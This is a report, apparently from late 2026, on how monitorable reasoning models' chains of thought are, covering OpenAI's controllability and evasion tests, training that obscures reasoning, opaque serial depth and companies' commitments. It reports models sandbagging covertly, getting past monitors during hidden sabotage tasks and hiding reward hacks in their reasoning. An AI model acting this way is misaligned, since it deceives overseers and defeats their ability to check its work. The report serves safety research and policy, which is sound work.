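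Model size was a clearer problem. OpenAI trained a family of models whose pretraining compute varied by a factor of about 100, then gave each the same reinforcement learning on mathematics, science and coding. A larger model does more computation for each token, so it can think more without writing. OpenAI found that a developer could run a smaller model with more reasoning instead of a large one with little, and get nearly the same ability with much better monitorability. The monitorability tax would be extra computation and a slight loss of capability. However, OpenAI trained each model only once, and the medium-sized one did not fit the trend well.

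OpenAI recovered some of the missing information by asking models a follow-up question, such as "Did you do something sketchy?", and the monitor did better as a result. Most of the improvement came from the new chain of thought rather than the reply, so the models were revealing more in their private reasoning than they told the user.

### From 1.7% to 60.9%

Chains of thought are also harder to monitor if a model can control what they look like. In March 2026, OpenAI tested whether models can do this and published the results as *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good*. The test suite, CoT-Control, has over 13,000 tasks. Each combines a problem from an existing benchmark with an instruction about the reasoning, such as to use only lowercase letters or to avoid certain words relevant to the problem. A model's controllability is the share of its chains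 of thought that follow the instruction.

The 13 models scored between 0.1% and 15.4%. They often wrote in their reasoning that they were breaking the instruction, but kept breaking it. Telling them that someone was monitoring them raised the scores only slightly. Larger models had somewhat more control, but reinforcement learning and longer reasoning reduced it. The score of one small open model, OLMo-3-7B, fell by more than a factor of ten during training on mathematics.

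Since companies were making models reason for longer and giving them more reinforcement learning, these results suggested that controllability might stay low. OpenAI cautioned that it did not understand why the scores were low or know whether they would stay low. It promised to report the scores for its future models as an early warning.

The warning came within six months. *Astra is hard to monitor* quotes passages from Astra's system card that give control scores on chains of 750 to 1,250 tokens: 1.7% for GPT-5.5 Thinking, 16.1% for Sol and 60.9% for Astra. Control rose about ninefold with Sol, before Astra reportedly introduced looped layers.

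Google was also affected. In October, Cheng (2026) reported in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, a series of short posts on LessWrong, that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro had stronger control over its chain of thought than any current model. Nobody noticed this when Google released it, because CoT-Control did not yet exist. Even Google's weaker models generally had more control than OpenAI's.

CoT-Control measures only whether a model can avoid a word on request, which is very different from hiding a plot, so OpenAI also tested evasion directly. It told Astra to sandbag (do badly on purpose) and to hide this from a monitor reading its reasoning. Astra could do this well enough that OpenAI thought it "would likely be unable to catch it reliably" if Astra sandbagged covertly. Astra could also shorten its chain of thought more than usual when it knew of a monitor and was doing something bad.

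Astra was much worse at evading detection when the hidden task was hard. In another test, OpenAI gave it a secret mathematics problem to solve alongside its main task. Astra solved such problems, but a monitor with access to its reasoning and actions, and told to look for irrelevant mathematics, detected the hidden work every time. OpenAI concluded that the risk of evasion might be largely limited to misbehaviour that needs no chain of thought. The notebook objection applies here, because planning in innocent-looking notes would be harder to recognise than mathematics unrelated to the main task.

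### OpenAI's study of 10 November 2026

In September, OpenAI said it was trying to understand why control had increased. Two months later, in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Wang, Pachocki and colleagues (2026) examined four parts of a model's development: pretraining, architecture, reinforcement learning and the use of data generated by other models.

The researchers measured two stand-ins for monitorability, no-chain-of-thought capability and controllability, rather than monitorability itself. They acknowledge that both are imperfect guides. A model might be able to solve hard problems without writing out its reasoning and still usually write it out.

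The researchers found that models reasoned better without a chain of thought when their base model, the one that comes out of pretraining, had lower perplexity, and after some changes in architecture. Reinforcement learning and model-generated data could increase controllability. They concluded that models will become harder to monitor through their chains of thought as companies scale them up.

Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. If a text has *N* tokens, and the model gives each token the probability *P* before seeing it, then

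perplexity = exp(−(1/*N*) × Σ ln *P*)

A perplexity of 4 means the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it had been choosing among four equally likely tokens. For example, if it gives one token a probability of 1/2 and the next 1/8, the perplexity of that two-token text is 4, because the geometric mean of the probabilities is 1/4.

Lower perplexity might go with better silent reasoning because people often leave steps out of what they write, and a model that can fill them in within one pass will predict their text better. Suppose a training text reads "The train covered 180 miles in 3 hours, an average speed of 60 miles an hour." The model has to predict "60" in the pass that follows "of", without a chance to write out the division. Pretraining therefore rewards a model for silently working through steps that reinforcement learning later teaches it to write out.

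This can happen without any increase in opaque serial depth, so a company could keep the kind of architecture safety researchers wanted and still build a model that needs less written reasoning.

The effect of reinforcement learning is more puzzling, because OpenAI had found the opposite in March. The two results may concern different kinds of training. OLMo-3-7B was trained on mathematics, where nobody checks how the reasoning reads. In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki pointed out that newer models also work with people, other AIs and software tools, and their reasoning is increasingly mixed with those exchanges. OpenAI has to supervise many of the exchanges, which blurs the boundary around the private reasoning. That would train a model to shape text very close to its chain of thought.

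Model-generated data could have a similar effect for another reason. A model that trains on other models' output may learn to treat their chains of thought as another writing style that it can imitate or change. *Astra is hard to monitor* adds that training data may now contain many discussions of how AI companies monitor reasoning, and criticises OpenAI for not considering this when it explained Astra's decline.

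### Did OpenAI change its position on architecture?

The November finding on architecture does not literally contradict what OpenAI said about Astra in September, though it looks like a reversal. OpenAI wrote in the system card that it was confident Astra's greater control over its chain of thought was not particularly due to architectural changes. The November study linked that control to reinforcement learning and model-generated data, and linked architecture to the ability to work without a chain of thought.

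Tomek Korbak's broader claim, that greater intelligence explained Astra's whole drop in monitorability, is harder to defend. The November study, which credits him as a co-author for work he did while at OpenAI, lists architecture among the things that can increase unwritten reasoning. Astra's loops may still have contributed very little, but OpenAI could no longer argue that architecture has nothing to do with monitorability in general.

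*Astra is hard to monitor* gives other reasons to doubt that general capability explains the whole decline. The writer would have expected a model of Astra's overall ability to reach about 5 to 9 minutes on silent mathematics, but the UK AI Security Institute estimated 30.9 minutes. The losses were also concentrated in tests of destructive actions, sabotage and health advice, where a model has most reason not to show its thinking. The writer calls the unexplained part of the decline "dark matter". Some of it may not be real, given the institute's warning about contamination.

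### Better prediction, less need to write

In the LessWrong post *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, published on 5 December, draganover (2026) compared evidence from several sources and found a strong correlation between the perplexity of base models and what the finished models could do without a chain of thought. The post cites OpenAI's November study, which related the perplexity of OpenAI's own models to the length of task they could do without written reasoning. draganover argues that every improvement in prediction tends to make models harder to monitor, and that architectural changes such as Astra's reported loops can add to the effect.

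A correlation across models can't separate the effect of perplexity from the effects of other improvements, since newer models also have better data, more parameters and more experienced developers. But the mechanism is plausible, and OpenAI's researchers reached the same conclusion with access to their own models.

If the relationship holds, it changes the problem that the early critics of Coconut described. A company can choose not to feed vectors back, and may lose little by it, but it can't easily avoid making its models better at predicting text, since that is what pretraining does. A limit on perplexity wouldn't be enough to preserve written reasoning either, because a company could stay within the limit and add loops.

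Latent reasoning is still a risk. Better prediction changes how hard a problem must be before a model needs to write out its reasoning, but with enough loops or continuous thoughts, a model might never need to.

### When training grades the reasoning

Developers can also damage the chain of thought by rewarding or punishing what it contains. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues made a monitor's verdict on the chain of thought part of the reward. With too much of this training, the model kept cheating but stopped revealing that it intended to. This is the main reason OpenAI avoids grading its models' reasoning.

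In October 2026, Google described a small training run, separate from its products, in which a penalty for reward hacking accidentally affected the model's written reasoning too. Reward hacking means getting a high score by a shortcut that defeats the purpose of the task. Cheng quotes the figures from the safety card for Gemini 4 Argon.

| | Change during training |
|---|---|
| Words associated with hacking in the reasoning | Down 61% |
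| Features of solutions associated with hacking | Up 26% |
| Share of hacks the model did not mention | From 11.2% to 36.4% |

Anyone who read only the text would have thought the problem was getting much smaller. If the 26% rise applies to the hacks themselves, for every 100 hacks at the start there were 126 at the end. The number not mentioned in the text rose from 11 to about 46, while the number mentioned fell only from 89 to 80. On these assumptions, the text still acknowledged most of the hacks, but in far fewer words.

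Google also did a comparable run in which the grader no longer had access to the reasoning. The amount of talk about hacking stayed roughly constant in that run, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the change. But it was a single small run, and a penalty on a large model might work faster or more slowly.

Anthropic and OpenAI have made similar mistakes. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* reports that Anthropic exposed the chain of thought of Claude Mythos Preview to the training signal in about 8% of episodes, and counts this as at least the company's second such incident. OpenAI accidentally graded chains of thought during reinforcement learning and concluded that this was unlikely to have had much effect. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during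 RL”* finds OpenAI's evidence largely convincing and estimates that it removes 80% of the additional concern the incident would otherwise have caused.

A company that avoids this mistake may still end up with misleading reasoning. *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* shows that this can happen even when the grader sees only the final output. A model that learns to write safe-looking answers may start to write safe-looking reasoning too. Safe-looking reasoning can also make a safe-looking answer more likely, because each token depends on the ones before it, and training then reinforces the reasoning along with the answer. The paper offers a remedy for each problem, and together they reduced the conflict between good outputs and readable reasoning.

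### Training for informative reasoning

If training can make the text less informative, it may also be able to do the reverse. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, propose an extra stage of training that rewards a chain of thought for being informative about the model's own output. They measure this by mutual information, which is the average over many cases of

log P(output | question, reasoning) − log P(output | question)

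The result is high when reading the reasoning makes the output much easier to predict. No monitor takes part in the training, so the model doesn't learn to fool one.

They tried this on three models whose reasoning had become less monitorable. One had learned to compress its chain of thought, one had learned to evade a monitor, and one had been trained on synthetic documents. Monitorability improved in all three. In models that had not lost monitorability, the training made unsafe responses easier to predict.

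The method may do less for cases like Astra's health questions. Even if the patient's opinion shifted the answer, a chain of thought that gives independent-sounding medical reasons makes the answer easy to predict, so it could earn a high reward without mentioning the opinion. The method looks more promising for Astra's short and empty chains of thought, which barely help a monitor predict what comes next.

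### Too fragile to rely on?

Outside testers at the UK AI Security Institute reported the same decline on 2 December 2026. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) wrote that many of the properties that make AI systems monitorable were weakening, some faster than expected. The institute had warned in May that this was likely without intervention, and had since tracked those properties in its tests of new models.

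Joshua Achiam of OpenAI believed the chain of thought had always been too fragile to rely on. The measurements support him on the fragility. Controllability went from negligible to substantial in two model generations, and three leading companies accidentally damaged or risked damaging their models' reasoning.

Companies would still lose something by giving up written reasoning. The investigators of the Hugging Face attack learned things from the agents' reasoning that they could not have learned from the agents' actions alone, and Astra still could not hide long mathematical work from a monitor that was looking for it. Developers can also control some causes of the decline. They can make a model reason for longer, keep graders from seeing its chain of thought, or accept a smaller model that writes more.

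## What have companies been asked to do, and what have they promised?

In January 2025, Caleb Biddulph said companies should not use continuous thoughts. He thought this might suit them commercially, since a model that reasons in English is easier to train, test and debug. He also asked people inside AI companies to argue against the technique.

A developer could easily follow this advice, because it knows whether it is feeding hidden states back into a model. Outsiders don't know, and Biddulph offered them no way to check. He also doubted that companies would listen if continuous thoughts proved much more efficient, since each would worry about its competitors. Read literally, the advice didn't cover looped layers.

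Biddulph also considered regulation, but expected it to be hard to enforce. If a law required AI models to explain their decisions, a company could train a latent reasoning model to give plausible explanations. Nobody could easily tell whether these described the model's real reasoning or were invented afterwards. He thought such laws would be easier to pass early, before companies had invested in latent reasoning and had a reason to oppose them.

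### The position paper of July 2025

Six months later, Korbak and 40 colleagues made a broader and more cautious request. Eleven of them worked at Google DeepMind, six at OpenAI and five at Anthropic. The group included Pachocki and Nanda, as well as Greenblatt, Hobbhahn and Kokotajlo from outside the companies. Four other experts endorsed the paper, including Geoffrey Hinton and Ilya Sutskever. But the researchers signed as individuals and noted that their employers didn't necessarily share their views, so the paper didn't commit any company to anything.

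They listed new architectures among the developments that could make the chain of thought less useful, citing Coconut and Huginn. They wrote that such models might not need to put any of their thoughts into words. However, they left open how much usefulness would be lost, and called for research on whether hybrid designs could keep some of the reasoning visible.

Korbak and colleagues asked developers to create standard tests of monitorability and publish the results in their system cards, along with the methods and limitations. They suggested measuring how clear the chain of thought is to another model, how well a model does hard tasks without writing out its reasoning, and whether altering the written reasoning changes the answer. They also suggested measuring directly how often a monitor catches misbehaviour.

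The recommendations on what to do with the results are much more tentative. A developer "might consider" whether to go ahead with an architecture that lacks a monitorable chain of thought, and might explain its decision in the system card if it releases the model. If monitorability falls during training, the developer might go back to an earlier version.

Korbak and colleagues set no minimum monitorability score, because nobody knew how much was enough. They also warned that a firm commitment to protect the chain of thought in its current form could rule out better safety methods. For example, grading a model's reasoning might improve its behaviour enough to justify a small loss of monitorability. They took no position on whether companies should show users the full reasoning, because public criticism might push companies to train the reasoning to look safe.

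The paper doesn't go as far as opposing models like Astra, though one commentator later described it as a statement against building them. Its requests are worded so loosely that they are hard to break. When OpenAI released Astra, it did much of what the paper asks, including publishing unfavourable test results. It didn't explain its choice of architecture, but the paper suggests doing so only for a model without a monitorable chain of thought, and monitors could still learn a good deal from Astra's.

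The request for shared tests had a more concrete result. In April 2026, Guan, Wang and colleagues released most of the datasets in OpenAI's test suite and the code for calculating its g-mean² score (*Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*). They also added a way to filter out test cases where random variation obscures the effect of a hint or other change. Other companies can now run the same tests on their own models. Outsiders still can't fully test a model like Astra, because OpenAI gives them only summaries of its reasoning.

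### "All else equal"

The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body founded by OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft. In a January 2026 issue brief on chain-of-thought monitorability, it recommended that, "all else equal", developers prefer architectures that need a chain of thought for long sequential reasoning, until interpretability methods can provide similar insight.

Engineers can check a design for this property before they train anything, which makes the norm more specific than anything in the 2025 paper. But companies consider latent reasoning because they expect it to produce a better or cheaper model, so all else isn't equal in the cases that matter. The Forum also wrote that other considerations may override its recommendations. Its example of a sensible refusal is an easy case, in which a developer turns down a slight gain in capability that would make the reasoning much less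 legible. It gave no guidance for a large gain.

According to Constantin, the EU's code of practice turns the reporting that the 2025 paper called for into a filing to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose AI models. The code is voluntary, though companies can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The AI Office can ask questions about a filing, which readers of a system card usually can't, but a duty to report poor monitorability doesn't require a company to fix it.

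### A test of results or a ban on designs

By early August 2026, a month before the Astra report, safety researchers were debating what a firmer commitment should look like. In the forum discussion *What is the right way to do a ban on neuralese*, Evan Hubinger of Anthropic proposed judging models by test results instead of design.

Hubinger wrote that the most important argument in AI companies' published risk reports is that models can't yet carry out sophisticated sabotage without a monitor or an audit catching them. In his view, latent reasoning is bad almost entirely to the extent that it enables such sabotage. He therefore proposed that companies use a model internally only if testers have tried hard to get it to complete difficult sabotage tasks undetected and it still fails.

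In such a test, the model has a main task, such as writing a program, and a secret, harmful side task. A monitor of similar ability watches for anything suspicious, using the interpretability tools the company uses in practice. The testers are checking whether the model could fool the monitor, not whether it would choose to.

People on both sides of the debate over latent reasoning could accept this rule. A latent reasoning model would pass if better interpretability can replace written reasoning. Otherwise, the company would have to improve its monitoring or undo the change that made the model harder to oversee. The rule would also cover a decline in oversight caused by better text prediction, which a ban on vectors would miss.

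Hubinger thought the hardest part was deciding how much help the model should get. Testers could start by training it on the sabotage tasks themselves, and he expected the models of the time to fail even with that training. He thought this test would eventually be too strict, and that testers should then instead apply about as much pressure to evade monitors as the model's real training does.

The rule also needs a limit on how often a model can get past monitors and still pass, and Hubinger didn't give one. When OpenAI told Astra to carry out certain sabotage tasks covertly, the model sometimes got past the company's own monitors. Without a limit, the rule doesn't settle whether OpenAI could have used Astra.

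The writer of one reply preferred Hubinger's rule to no commitment, but also wanted companies to agree not to train neuralese models. By the time anyone can run the sabotage tests, a company has already paid for the model and its staff want to release it. The writer expected staff to argue, with every new model, that the testers pushed too hard or that the results don't apply to real use. Undoing a change of architecture means repeating the training run, so the writer expected companies to settle for something cheaper, such as a little extra training to repair monitorability, and then to decide in their own favour that it had worked.

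The tests would also cover only the kinds of misbehaviour their designers had thought of. Written reasoning can reveal problems that nobody was looking for, and a company could lose this benefit without its test scores changing.

One response was that researchers could more easily get a design dropped from the next training run once they had clear evidence against it. The person who replied agreed that evidence would help but feared it would come too late. A new architecture might not make the first model much better at unwritten reasoning but could make that ability grow faster from one model to the next.

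Suppose the length of task a model can do without writing out its reasoning doubles each generation under the old design and triples under the new one. If the first model with the new design is exactly on the old trend, the second will be at 1.5 times the trend and the third at 2.25 times. The company could easily mistake a factor of 1.5 for measurement error, and by the third model it may depend on the design.

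Astra partly supports the reply. The UK AI Security Institute's estimate of what the model could do without writing out its reasoning rose almost ninefold in one generation, so the change was not gradual. But this evidence came only after OpenAI had trained the model, and outsiders couldn't tell how much of the increase came from looped layers.

Others in the discussion disagreed about which rule could be written down. One thought "neuralese" was too vague for a binding rule and preferred Hubinger's test, because that test would limit any kind of scaling that makes models harder to monitor. Another replied that a ban on architectures whose sequential computation can grow without limit is feasible, because they have a precise mathematical definition.

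### Counting a model's depth

Opaque serial depth, the longest chain of computation between readable points, is the most detailed attempt at such a definition. Brown-Cohen and colleagues at Google DeepMind devised the measure and published code that calculates upper bounds on it for many architectures. Sheffield and colleagues at Redwood Research then wrote a version for companies to use in public reports.

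Their version defines readable output more specifically. The model must first have learned to produce the output by imitating material people can understand, such as text, code or images. Virtually all the output's tokens must have got their meanings that way, and developers must not have changed the model to treat them as another kind of data. Training must also not send error signals backwards through the tokens.

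Sheffield and colleagues worked through the count for Gemma 3 1B, Google's small open model. Most of the depth comes from adding up long lists of numbers in pairs. A list of 1,152 numbers takes 11 rounds, but two of the model's numbers fit into each 32-bit value, which saves one round. The table shows the count for one ordinary layer.

| Step | Depth |
|---|---:|
| Prepare the vectors for attention | 10 |
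| Compare positions in the text | 9 |
| Turn the comparisons into weights | 2 |
| Add up information from 512 positions | 10 |
| Divide by the total weight | 1 |
| Combine the results | 10 |
| Rescale and add to the layer's input | 3 |
| Feed-forward step | 28 |
| **Total** | **73** |

Gemma has 22 layers of this kind. Four others can look back over 32,768 positions instead of 512, which takes 6 more rounds of addition, so each has a depth of 79. Choosing the output token adds 32:

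(22 × 73) + (4 × 79) + 32 = 1,954

The same researchers' rule of thumb gives a very close figure for this model, 1,976. But Brown-Cohen and colleagues put its depth at up to 4,490, because they allow fewer kinds of basic operation and fewer shortcuts. A company could more than halve its reported depth by changing the method. To prevent this, Sheffield and colleagues want companies to report depth as a multiple of an open model's, measuring both the same way. This would also reveal less about a secret design.

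Much of Sheffield and colleagues' definition is meant to stop a company from making a deep model look shallow. For example, a developer could use a natural language autoencoder to turn a model's vectors into English and back again at every step. Text would appear throughout the computation, but training would have shaped it to preserve the vectors, so its ordinary meaning might have little to do with the model's reasoning. The developer could remove the text to save time and get nearly the same results. Under the definition, the whole chain counts as opaque.

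They also count chains of memories that a model stores as vectors, vectors that agents send each other, and updates a model makes to its own weights while working on a problem. A company can't report the depth of a shallower model just because that model gets similar test scores. Any function can be computed at low depth by a large enough circuit, so the circuit a company uses to claim a low depth is limited to 10²⁶ operations.

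Sheffield and colleagues worry that a shallow model trained on a deep model's output might pick up skills it could never have developed alone, such as hiding messages in its chain of thought. The shallow model's depth would stay low, so they suggest that companies disclose when they train a model this way.

The measure can also make a model look worse than it is. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a Chinese open model, repeatedly rescales groups of 16 numbers, which adds 12,200 to its depth. These steps use nothing the model has learned, so they can't contain a hidden plan. Sheffield and colleagues call this a flaw in their definition and suggest that companies explain such exceptions. They also acknowledge that depth can miss the danger of many recurrent agents switching from text to vectors to communicate. To catch that, they suggest also tracking the total computation that AI systems do together without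 readable text.

They don't propose a maximum depth, but their figures suggest that a limit would barely restrict ordinary development. In open models, depth has grown roughly with the fourth root of the number of parameters in use at once. If companies keep multiplying their training compute by five each year, depth should grow about 22% a year, doubling every three to four years. Ordinary models would therefore stay within a limit of twice the current depth until about 2030, while a model that reasoned like Coconut would exceed it with its second continuous thought.

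### What Redwood asked companies to publish

Nine days after the Astra report, Redwood Research's *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026) set out how companies could use the measure. They would regularly publish the rough range of depths across their general-purpose models, and an outside organisation would confirm the figures. The range would cover internal prototypes at least as capable as the best public models of six months earlier. Including prototypes partly answers the worry that evidence arrives too late, because a company loses less by abandoning a prototype than a finished model.

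Redwood suggests that interviews with employees, along with a way for them to report false statements, could be enough, so the outside organisation wouldn't need to see the designs. This protects trade secrets, but it works only if employees know the facts and are willing to disclose them.

Companies would also publish evidence about how well their models can be monitored, perhaps every six months, and let outside experts see the unedited results and run their own tests. In a basic test, the developer tells a model to do a harmful side task without alerting the monitor. In harder versions, testers improve the instructions or train the model to evade detection. Some of this training is necessary because the model might deliberately do badly on the test.

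Finally, each company would publish a policy on latent reasoning. It would describe which designs the company considers risky, what evidence would show that such a design is safe to monitor, and how the company weighs monitorability against performance. Redwood also wants to know roughly how much computing power and how many researchers each company devotes to such designs.

These reports wouldn't stop a company from building anything, but they would be easier to agree on than a ban. Companies could also use them to check whether a rumour about a rival was true before copying the rival. Pachocki's comparison of Astra's depth with GPT-4's is an informal version of such a report, without a published method or outside confirmation.

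### What the companies had promised by December 2026

OpenAI has made the most promises and has so far kept its most specific one. In March 2026, it promised to report how well its future models can control their chains of thought. It did so for Astra in September, although the result was bad.

OpenAI's promise to accept no further loss of monitoring "beyond a limit" is much harder to check without a stated limit. The company would presumably also judge for itself whether new evidence of good behaviour justified exceeding that limit. Its reported restraint with looping in Astra doesn't commit it to anything in later models.

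In November, Pachocki and colleagues at OpenAI called monitorability a core pillar of the company's safety cases, its formal arguments that a model is safe enough. Because scaling up tends to make models harder to monitor, OpenAI may soon have to choose between keeping to its unstated limit and building a more capable model, even if it never adds another loop.

Google's researchers have done more than anyone to make depth measurable, but the company doesn't appear to have promised to keep its main Gemini models below any particular depth.

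Anthropic doesn't appear to have made a public promise about latent reasoning either. According to Sheffield and colleagues, its system card for Claude Mythos Preview suggests that models can handle reworded versions of their reasoning after some extra training. This is evidence that the models rely on the ordinary meaning of the words, but it isn't a commitment to keep it that way. Hubinger presented his proposed rule as his own view.

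AI companies seem to have made no joint commitment on latent reasoning by early December 2026, although several people at OpenAI had asked for one. Tomek Korbak, then at OpenAI, said he would love leading companies to agree never to train a large recurrent or otherwise unmonitorable model. His colleague Micah Carroll wanted them to agree on limits for monitorability. Pachocki wrote that voluntary safety policies should develop into "widely mandated safety bars", which auditors, governments or international bodies could enforce.

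The Information's *Inside the AI Industry’s Behind-the-Scenes Push to Police Itself* reported in September that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google were discussing a joint standards body. On 29 September, those three companies signed a White House accord with Meta, xAI and Nvidia. *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes the accord's commitments as voluntary.

Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the accord has four points and focuses on independent audits and internal controls. An audit could be a good way to confirm a model's depth, if the companies let auditors ask about it.

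Governments had few other ways to check. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) draws on the British AI Security Institute's tests of models before their release, but the institute ran out of time to test Astra as an agent. In *Suspicious Minds* (2026), the legal scholars O'Keefe and Winter argue that AI companies must not make their systems more capable in ways that make them harder for people to scrutinise. To turn that principle into a law about architecture, legislators would still have to choose a measure and a limit, and give someone the power to inspect unreleased models.
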